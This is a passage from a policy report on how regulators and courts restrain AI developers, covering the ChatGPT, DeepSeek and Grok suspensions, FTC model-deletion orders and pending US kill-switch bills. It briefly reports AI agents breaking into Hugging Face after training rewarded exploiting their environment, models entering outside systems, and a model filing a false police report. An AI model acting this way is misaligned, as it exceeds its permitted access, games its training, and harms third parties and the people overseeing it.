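OpenAI could object that "unfair" and "nuisance" are too vague to tell a developer how to test a model. Vagueness is a serious problem for penalties, which punish conduct the company may not have known was illegal. It matters less for an injunction, because OpenAI would receive specific instructions before it could be punished for breaking them. Anthropic did not receive such instructions from the Commerce Department. The deception claim is also less vague than the nuisance claim, because the standard is OpenAI's own assurances. Courts may also be reluctant to strike down AI rules for vagueness. xAI made that argument, among others, against California's training-data law, and a judge refused to block the law because the company had not shown that it would probably win, according to The American Bazaar. That case is on appeal.

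A deeper objection is that judges should not make AI safety policy. A judge hears from two parties about one company, has no technical staff, and may have to decide how much risk from testing is acceptable. The legislature also considered the question when it passed SB 53, with lower penalties and narrower reporting duties than the bill's sponsors first wanted. OpenAI could say that Bonta is asking the court for what the legislature left out. California courts sometimes decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to run an industry.

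Bonta has a good reply, because the state's supreme court has held that this law exempts only conduct the legislature has clearly permitted. Under that holding, the legislature does not permit conduct merely by failing to ban it, and nothing in SB 53 permits a developer's agents to break into other companies. No California agency licenses AI tests, so a judge who declined to act would not be leaving the matter to a better-qualified regulator. Still, the objection is a reason to prefer an order requiring a few safeguards, reviewed by outside specialists, over one that tries to regulate all of OpenAI's research.

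Pusateri's objection that the state singled out OpenAI is partly right, because Anthropic's models have also entered outside systems. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. But private plaintiffs, unlike the state, can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property.

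A prosecutor who can prove a case against one company does not have to wait for a case against the others, and the attack on Hugging Face was unusually serious. The objection that California is singling out OpenAI has more force against the remedy than against the suit itself. If only OpenAI had to use a stricter sandbox, the public would be safer from OpenAI, but its competitors could run the same dangerous tests more cheaply and gain an advantage over it. The state could reduce this unfairness by seeking similar terms from other developers or by asking the legislature to require them of all developers.

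OpenAI might also argue that federal law overrides the state's claims. President Trump's executive order tries to discourage state regulation of AI by threatening lawsuits and lost funding, but Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that the order cannot prevent states from passing laws. The Federal Communications Commission has also considered overriding state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* reports that a group of attorneys general argued the commission has no authority to do so.

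Congress could override state law by statute, but it has not passed one on testing frontier models. Depending on its wording, even a statute that displaced state AI laws might not block this suit, because nuisance and unfair-competition law apply to every business and do not mention AI. In September, Bonta and 24 other attorneys general urged Congress to require federal oversight of AI safety testing while expressly preserving states' power to enforce their own stricter laws.

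## Suspensions by national authorities: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Regulators in other countries have stopped chatbots within days and, unlike California, did not have to go to court first. They mostly used privacy and obscenity laws older than the chatbots. Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, Italy and South Korea acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's Grok in January 2026. All of these measures responded to an alleged breach of existing rules, which the US order against Anthropic did not.

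### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press and began an inquiry that soon extended beyond the bug. It alleged that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, had not told people about the collection, and did not check its users' ages.

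The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58 lets a national authority limit or completely ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. On March 30, ten days after the bug, the Garante's president signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The full panel ratified it on April 8. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found no earlier press article that hinted at a ban.

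The order concerned data, but ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked internet addresses in Italy on March 31. It had 20 days to tell the Garante what it was doing to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI's task was easier than Anthropic's in 2026, when Anthropic had to shut down worldwide because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. The Garante's order depended on where people were, which an internet address indicates reasonably well.

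OpenAI negotiated instead of suing. It offered a meeting on April 3, spoke to the Garante's panel by video on April 5, and asked for the order to be lifted in letters over the next two days. On April 11, the Garante set out its terms in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which lists nine measures. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by April 30, and the Garante would suspend the March order as soon as OpenAI had done so.

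The seven measures required OpenAI to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and to show it to Italian users before they registered. OpenAI had to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It also had to let them have false statements about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, have their data erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or on its "legitimate interest". Returning users had to state their age.

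The other two measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan by May 31 for proper age verification starting September 30.

ChatGPT came back on April 28, four weeks after the block began. The terms were fairly mild for a company accused of building its product on unlawfully collected data. OpenAI did not have to delete or retrain a model, and a child could get past the age check by entering a false date of birth. The Garante also let the service return without deciding whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training data, and left that question to its continuing investigation.

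### The fine for the same conduct

The investigation led to a €15 million fine, which the Garante decided on November 2, 2024 and announced that December. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports about the same bug. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the data breach, had not identified a legal basis for training before it began, had informed people poorly, and had no system for checking ages. It also found that OpenAI had never carried out the information campaign due in May 2023, which OpenAI contested. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign.

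OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, ThePrint reported, which would put that revenue at a little under €1 million. The Garante said it had taken the company's cooperative stance into account, so the fine could have been higher.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The appeal had already automatically suspended the duty to run a new campaign. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

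Under the GDPR, a company answers chiefly to the authority of the country where it has its main European base. OpenAI had no base in the EU when the bug occurred. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days later, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on February 15, 2024. By then the Garante had been pursuing its sanctions case for three weeks. The court held that the Garante had not yet reached a final decision and so should have handed the case to the Irish authority at that point.

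The Garante had sent Ireland only the violations it considered continuing, and argued that it could still punish those completed before February 15. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The distinction would also have forced a court to examine the violations in detail to decide whether the regulator had been entitled to examine them. Other national authorities with open cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

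The court did not consider OpenAI's other nine arguments, so whether the company broke the law remains undecided. By then, the Garante had removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The order therefore got OpenAI to change its practices in four weeks, while the fine came nineteen months after the bug and achieved nothing. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as AI regulation offers, since the same regulator sanctioned the same company for largely the same conduct. However, the fine failed on a point of jurisdiction unrelated to its being a fine, and the Garante could have avoided the problem by deciding before February 15, 2024. The order might also have failed in court. OpenAI had the right to challenge it but never did, perhaps because negotiating was the quicker way to restore service.

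Speed also helped because the order took effect before OpenAI could come under a different lead regulator. The GDPR still lets any national authority adopt provisional measures for up to three months in an emergency, whichever country is in the lead, and the Rome court mentioned this exception. An authority in Italy's position today could probably repeat the 2023 suspension against a company based in Ireland, but it would have to leave the fine to the Irish regulator.

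Lost sales probably did not make OpenAI comply. If its own figure is right, a month without Italian customers cost it far less than €15 million. The company had more reason to worry about the rest of Europe, where other privacy authorities were examining ChatGPT and set up a joint task force on April 13, 2023.

### What the ban cost people in Italy

A suspension also hurts users, who have broken no rule. Because the Italian ban was sudden and applied only within the country, economists could treat it as a natural experiment and compare Italians with people in similar countries who kept their access.

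Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile published about 50% fewer releases, meaning finished versions of software, over the first two business days of the ban, and that releases then recovered. This is weak evidence of a fall in overall output, because releases are rare and the broader measures of activity showed no significant fall.

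The same economists have since replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They tracked over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, but the number of issues (reported bugs and requests) that Italian users closed fell by nearly a third. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that faulty code from ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down, though they could not rule out that ChatGPT had been distracting them.

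*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and reached a different result. It compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks, eight before the ban, four during it and four after. Productivity, measured by counting new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages. Beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, nearly the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

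The longer window is an advantage, since four days around Easter are a poor guide to a whole month. But 6.4% is an average across all developers, including the many who had never used ChatGPT and those who got around the block. The loss among those who lost access would have to be considerably larger, which seems like a lot for a four-month-old chatbot when GitHub's own coding assistant was still available in Italy. The ban probably did set programmers back, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

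The stock market estimates are less certain. Bertomeu and colleagues compared listed Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, and found that firms whose work ChatGPT could more easily do or assist lost about 9% relative to less exposed firms during the ban. Smaller and younger companies did worst. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. The exposed firms' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, though they should have if investors had been reacting only to the loss of the tool. The economists think investors may have lost confidence in AI-dependent firms' prospects under Italian regulation, but something unrelated to the ban could also have depressed the same shares.

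Their later, published paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts, where the comparison is cleaner because Italian and foreign analysts often cover the same company. It found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than their foreign counterparts during the ban, and that forecasts became less accurate.

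Some Italians did not lose access. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a connection through another country, so a user in Milan can appear to be in Paris. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on the first working day of the ban, on a scale where 100 is the busiest moment of the period, and were about 21 points higher on average over the week. Searches don't measure VPN use, for which the economists had no daily data, but they did have figures for Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians reaching Tor through unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

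The order still worked on OpenAI even though users could evade the block, because the company had to satisfy the Garante to serve Italy openly. Evasion is a bigger problem when the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from people, because those most determined to get it are also the most likely to install a VPN.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and how they used it. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

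In a press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante called the answer wholly insufficient. On January 30, two days after its first question, it banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. It used the same article of the GDPR as in 2023 but cited more breaches, several of them hard to dispute. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards, had published its privacy policy only in English, had not explained the legal basis for each use of data, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. The authority also counted the evasive reply as a breach of the duty to cooperate.

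When the Garante checked on January 30, the app was no longer in the app stores, but the website still worked for people who had already registered. Their continued access undercut the claim that DeepSeek did not serve Italy.

The Garante called its limitation on DeepSeek "definitive", although it had adopted the measure urgently and had only just opened an investigation. The order has no end date and doesn't list conditions under which DeepSeek could return. OpenAI received such a list within two weeks of the order against it, but it had offered to cooperate after four days, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it. The Garante threatened fines and criminal penalties for disobedience, though these threats mean less to a company with no staff or offices in Italy.

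South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, took a gentler approach to DeepSeek and got more cooperation. DeepSeek had launched its app there in January without asking users' consent to send their data abroad. By mid-February it had acknowledged paying too little attention to Korean privacy law. Fortune (2025) reported that the commission thought fully fixing the problems would take a long time, so it "recommended" that DeepSeek suspend the service in the meantime, and the company agreed. Downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on February 15. The Korea Times (2025) noted that this seemed to be the first time DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily, and that China's government urged countries not to politicise technology.

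The suspension covered only new downloads, so people who already had the app could keep using it. DeepSeek could have refused, so the suspension was not quite a sanction, but the commission could have responded to a refusal by opening a formal case.

The commission reported on April 24 that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without consent. It found that DeepSeek had also passed users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said that it had done this to improve the user experience and had blocked the transfer of prompts from April 10, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company had therefore fixed one of its worst faults while downloads were still suspended.

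The commission told DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, publish its privacy policy in Korean, and check for and delete children's data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) called these instructions orders, while others called them recommendations. Both descriptions are defensible because Korean privacy law treats a company that accepts such a recommendation as having received a corrective order.

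Downloads resumed on April 28, about ten weeks after they stopped. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted the recommendations only in part. It had published a Korean policy with a section on Korean law, let users refuse to have their data sent abroad or used for training, and declared that it did not serve children under 14. But as in the Everalbum case, deletion was harder to check than to order, and the commission could not yet confirm that anyone had deleted the prompts at Volcano.

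The regulator was evidently pleased with the voluntary suspension and the corrections that followed. In November 2025 it presented them in the final round of a national competition for good administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

DeepSeek's attitude to the two countries differed before either regulator acted. It admitted shortcomings in South Korea but denied being present in Italy, so the comparison does not show that recommendations work better than orders. It does suggest that a suspension changes a company's behaviour only if the company wants to return and knows what it must do to be allowed back.

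### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, often by replying to a picture a woman had posted of herself. Grok publicly posted large numbers of such images, some of which showed minors.

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia's communications regulator followed the next day. Indonesia relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content, including pornography, off their systems. Malaysian law prohibits sending obscene or grossly offensive content over a network and lets the regulator call on internet providers to help prevent such offences.

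Malaysia's regulator first sent notices to X and xAI, on January 3 and January 8, demanding effective safeguards. It said the companies replied mainly by pointing to their tools for users to report abuse. Reporting an image does little for its victim after thousands of people have seen it, so the regulator restricted access to Grok until the companies prevented such images from being made.

Italy needed OpenAI to carry out its order, but Indonesia and Malaysia could act without xAI because local internet providers blocked Grok. This is useful against a company that ignores a regulator. However, people in Malaysia could get around the block with a VPN or a small change of settings, and Grok's account on X kept answering users there.

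X changed the tool in two steps. On January 9, before either block, it limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, but people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. This did not satisfy governments, since it turned an abusive feature into a paid one. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

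The second step came four days after the Indonesian block, but the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia were not the only pressure on X and xAI. In the same week, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation that could have ended in a court-ordered block, and California's attorney general began an inquiry. The European Commission had already ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. Nobody outside the two companies can say which of these actions mattered most.

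Malaysia restored access on January 23, after twelve days, saying that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia conditionally restored access on February 1, after X sent the ministry a letter describing its measures. The ministry said it would test them and block Grok again if the violations returned. The Philippines had also blocked Grok in the meantime but lifted its block within about a week.

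The new limits did not fully work. In tests after they took effect, Reuters reporters still got Grok to produce sexualised images of people, even when they told it that those people had not consented. In late March the Amsterdam court still found its injunction necessary.

### The European Commission's investigation of Grok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on January 26, 2026, under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the Commission is investigating whether X did so before adding Grok's features. The case depends on Grok being part of X, which has enough European users to fall under the Act's strictest duties, rather than on any provision about AI models.

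The Commission could have tried to suspend the feature at once, because the Digital Services Act allows interim measures when users face an urgent risk of serious harm and the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The Commission ordered none when it opened the case, twelve days after X had restricted the tool, but warned that it might if X failed to make meaningful adjustments.

Such a warning can be enough to make a company withdraw a feature. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that paid users for watching videos, which it feared was addictive. TikTok suspended the scheme in the EU two days later and that August made a binding commitment not to bring it back. However, TikTok could give up a minor promotion more easily than X could give up Grok, and the Commission had named the exact feature it meant to stop.

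The Commission's earlier case against X took two years to produce a fine. At that pace, the Commission would decide the Grok case in early 2028, long after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, negotiated with X and restored access. The slower procedure should give X a fuller chance to defend itself and result in a reasoned decision that other companies can learn from, but it does little to help people whose pictures are circulating now.

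### What the suspensions have in common

These authorities relied on missing consent, an inadequate privacy notice or obscene pictures, which a privacy or media regulator can establish without testing a model in a laboratory. None of them had to judge how capable or dangerous a model was in general. In most cases, this let them act between two days and about two weeks after taking up the matter. South Korea took somewhat longer and issued only a recommendation.

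The narrow grounds also limited what the regulators could ask for. Once OpenAI had published its notices and opt-outs, the Garante had little reason to keep ChatGPT offline, even though the model had not changed. Only the Grok blocks targeted what a chatbot produced, and even then the companies could respond by restricting one function. These laws would have been of little help to a regulator worried about a model's ability to plan cyberattacks. The AI Act's powers over models are meant to fill that gap.

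The suspensions that ended were short, lasting from about a week in the Philippines to about ten weeks in South Korea. Italy's order against DeepSeek is the exception, since the Garante set no time limit and did not tell the company how to get it lifted. It is also the case where the company conceded least.

In each of the other cases, the regulator let the service return before the company had done everything asked of it, or before anyone had checked that it had. This is understandable, because a longer suspension deprives users of the service and some repairs take months. But the regulator gives up most of its leverage once the service returns. OpenAI met the seven conditions for returning to the Italian market but then, by the Garante's account, failed to run the information campaign due two weeks later. The Garante had kept the right to act again if OpenAI fell short, but it did not reinstate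 the suspension. It cited the failure as one of the reasons for the fine, which OpenAI never had to pay.

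## Orders to delete models and change practices: the US Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used compelled remediation against technology companies more than any other US agency, and several of its orders required them to delete models. Its orders usually last twenty years, and a company risks a penalty each time it violates one. The FTC therefore keeps its leverage much longer than the Garante, which lost most of its leverage over OpenAI once ChatGPT was back online in Italy.

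The FTC enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices but generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can seek a fine if the company breaks certain narrower rules, such as the one on children's privacy, or disobeys an existing FTC order. Most companies therefore face an order before any fine.

### Four deletion orders

Lawyers call an order to delete a model "algorithmic disgorgement", after the remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. The law firm Weil (2021) reported that Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, drew the same comparison that year. Until then, the FTC had usually let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data.

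An early exception was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used an app to collect data about Facebook users and their friends in order to profile voters. In November 2019 the FTC's *Final Order* told the company to destroy the data and everything derived even partly from it, including algorithms and equations. The company had ten days to do this once the order took effect, and thirty to confirm it in a sworn statement. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. But it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute, so the order probably had little practical effect.

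Everalbum, the photo-app company, was still in business when it settled in 2021. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, it had 30 days to delete the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical face descriptions it had made without consent, and all models developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. The clause on models has no exception for consent, so read literally, it covers even a model trained only on pictures of people who had agreed. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury.

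In March 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The FTC alleged that they had used a weight-loss app to collect data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The companies had 30 days to destroy the data unless parents consented, and 90 days to destroy any models built with it and swear that they had done so, according to a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). They also paid a $1.5 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because they had allegedly broken the children's privacy rule. The FTC's announcement doesn't identify any model built from the data, so the order to delete models may have been only a small burden on WW.

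The drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The company settled in December 2023, and a federal judge entered the order on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC.

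The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, including in online shops. It also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the pictures the system had used and any models derived from them. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to find every outside company that had received the pictures or models, tell the companies to delete them, and demand written confirmation, which it then had to forward to the FTC. Some of those companies could probably have refused, because they were not parties to the settlement.

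These cases are weak evidence of what the FTC could do to a large AI developer. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid agreed to their orders, and Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself. None of the four cases tested in court whether the FTC can make an unwilling company delete a model.

### What a consent order contains

An FTC consent order resembles the consent judgments that states negotiate, except that the commission can make the settlement binding without a judge. Everalbum's order, a basic example, bars the company from misleading people about how it handles their data. The company must create certain records for ten years and keep each one for at least five. It must report on its compliance after a year and answer written questions from the FTC within ten days. FTC staff may interview employees who agree to talk, and may pose as customers. The order binds any successor company and lasts twenty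 years, or longer if the FTC goes to court over a violation.

Everalbum did not have to hire an outside assessor, so no independent expert checked whether the models were gone.

Rite Aid's order is stricter. The company must run a data-security programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for twenty years. Rite Aid proposes the assessor, but an FTC official can reject its choice. The assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say, and must list the evidence examined and the hours each person worked. The chief executive must certify every year that the company has complied. Yet the assessor examines only data security. Rite Aid itself assesses the risks of any other biometric surveillance it uses, and the order does not require independent confirmation that it deleted the models.

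An order that requires a programme has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" data-security programme without defining what that meant. The Rite Aid order is much more detailed and requires, for example, vulnerability tests every four months. Security specialists broadly agree on such measures, but there is less agreement on what a safe testing programme for frontier models would contain, so the FTC would find it harder to write an enforceable order.

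A company that breaches an order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If a developer secretly kept a forbidden model for a year and a court counted each day as one violation, the developer could owe roughly $19 million, while training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions. The FTC could seek much more by counting each affected customer as a violation, and the court could also issue an injunction.

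### Facebook's two orders

Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over charges that it had misled users about privacy. The order prohibited further deception and required a privacy programme with regular outside assessments. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook began violating the order within months. It removed a warning to users that apps their friends used could see their information, and kept sharing the information. In 2014 it announced that it would stop, but it allegedly continued sharing the information with some developers until at least June 2018.

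The assessments did not stop this. The accounting firm PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were effective during the two years to February 2017. The FTC opened its investigation only in 2018, after newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost twenty times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere in the world. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, or three times the share that the EU's AI Act allows for a fine. The 2012 order failed to prevent the alleged violations, but it made the fine possible, since the FTC could not have imposed a comparable penalty for a first offence. This is a reason to see orders and fines as parts of one sanction, with the order defining the conduct that the fine later punishes. However, the public had to put up with six years of alleged violations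 before the fine was imposed.

In the 2019 settlement, the FTC tried to fix the weak supervision. Facebook had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, and only that committee could remove the officers in charge of compliance. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and could face personal civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. The new assessor, whom the FTC could remove, had to gather evidence independently. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launching it.

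In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaching the new order too, based partly on gaps the assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta disputed the charge. The stricter supervision had brought problems to the FTC's attention sooner, but it had not made the company comply reliably.

### Could the FTC make a developer delete a frontier model?

The FTC would have the strongest case for deletion if a developer had trained a model on illegally obtained data, such as children's conversations with a chatbot. Suppose those conversations made up one ten-thousandth of the training data for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The FTC's order against Everalbum sets no minimum share, so an order with the same wording would require the developer to delete the whole model.

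The developer would call this disproportionate. Courts generally uphold an FTC remedy if it bears a reasonable relation to the violation, but destroying a model that millions of people use might fail even that lenient test. The FTC could reply that requiring any minimum share of unlawful data would let a company protect a model built on stolen data by adding enough lawful data. That reply is convincing for a face-recognition model that could not exist without the users' photographs, but less so if the developer's model would have worked just as well without the conversations.

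A court might prefer to let the developer keep the model until it had trained a replacement without the data. This would cost the developer much less, since frontier developers replace their models often anyway. By the time a case ended, the model might already be obsolete. Researchers have also developed ways to make a model "unlearn" particular data, but the knowledge often comes back after a little further training.

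Because models become outdated so quickly, how an order treats models derived from the deleted one may matter more than the deletion itself. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, and use older models to prepare data for newer ones. Everalbum had to delete models it had developed "using" biometric information. Under that wording, the developer of a distilled model could argue that it had used only another model's answers, not the original data. Cambridge Analytica's order leaves less room for this argument, because it covers any work product that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data. Wording that broad could eventually cover nearly every model a developer makes, which would strengthen the objection that the order was disproportionate.

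Deletion suits a safety failure less well than it suits illegally collected data. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI attributed the incident partly to training that had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Deleting some of the data would not correct that, and developers often cannot trace a behaviour to particular examples. The FTC could seek deletion of the whole model on the ground that releasing it was unfair to consumers, but it would have to show that the model caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the model's benefits did not outweigh it. The last would be very hard to show for a widely useful model.

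The FTC would also need to find the copies of the model. A large developer may keep a model in several data centres and on backup systems, or license it to cloud companies. An instruction to delete, like the one Rite Aid had to send, might work with a few known business partners, but not with everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. But a false sworn statement that a model had been deleted might be riskier for a frontier developer than for a small company like Everalbum, because more employees would know that the model still existed and could report it.

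### The FTC's position since 2025

The FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI products. In December 2024 it ordered Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool, to stop offering any service for generating customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who had dissented, became chairman the following month. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

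The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* said that the agency's own complaint against Rytr had not described a violation. Some of Rytr's users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using them to deceive people. The FTC also said that the complaint had not shown substantial injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits.

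The criticism of the evidence is partly fair, since a company can use the tool to draft an honest review. But the facts had not changed since 2024, only the commission's majority and the government's policy, and Rytr's order lasted just over a year. A developer that expects a friendlier majority may therefore take a twenty-year order less seriously, or agree to one more readily.

The FTC did not use its deletion power in a case that seemed to suit it. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, without the users' knowledge. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, in March 2026 without a financial penalty. The settlement did not require Clarifai to delete anything, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of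 wrongdoing, still deleted the photos and the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7, which suggests the agency had at least taken an interest.

The FTC may also hinder states that want developers to change their models. In a proposed policy statement, it warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A developer could therefore face a federal case for making a change that a state required.

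However, Curi (2026) reported on October 15, 2026, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The subpoenas require the companies to hand over evidence, but not to change how they build or test models.

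The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering whether the companies exaggerated their safety precautions, as California alleges OpenAI did in its suit against the company. Such a case would be consistent with the Rytr decision, in which the FTC promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities. It would more likely end in a consent order requiring a testing programme and an outside assessor than in an order to delete a model. The FTC could then seek a fine if the company again misled the public about its testing.

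## Bills that would let the US government stop a deployment

US officials have acted against frontier developers under export-control, procurement and consumer-protection laws that Congress did not write with AI models in mind. Members of Congress have proposed several powers designed specifically for acting against these developers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Two of the bills would make release conditional on government testing. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Democratic senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would make developers give the National Security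 Agency access to a frontier model 21 days before release.

Two House bills from July 2026 would let an official halt a model directly. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce.

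| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Warner bill | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nobody: the ban is automatic | Standards agency NIST finds the breach; Attorney General enforces | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ground | Developer skips testing or withholds material | Developer gave the NSA no early access | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
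| Stage | Release | Release | After an incident | Development, internal use or release |
| Duration | Until the developer takes part; programme ends after 7 years | Until the developer gives access | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Hearing and appeal | No provision | 7 days to comply before enforcement | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Hearing on request; court review of final orders |
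| Disobedience | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations |

### Testing as a condition of release

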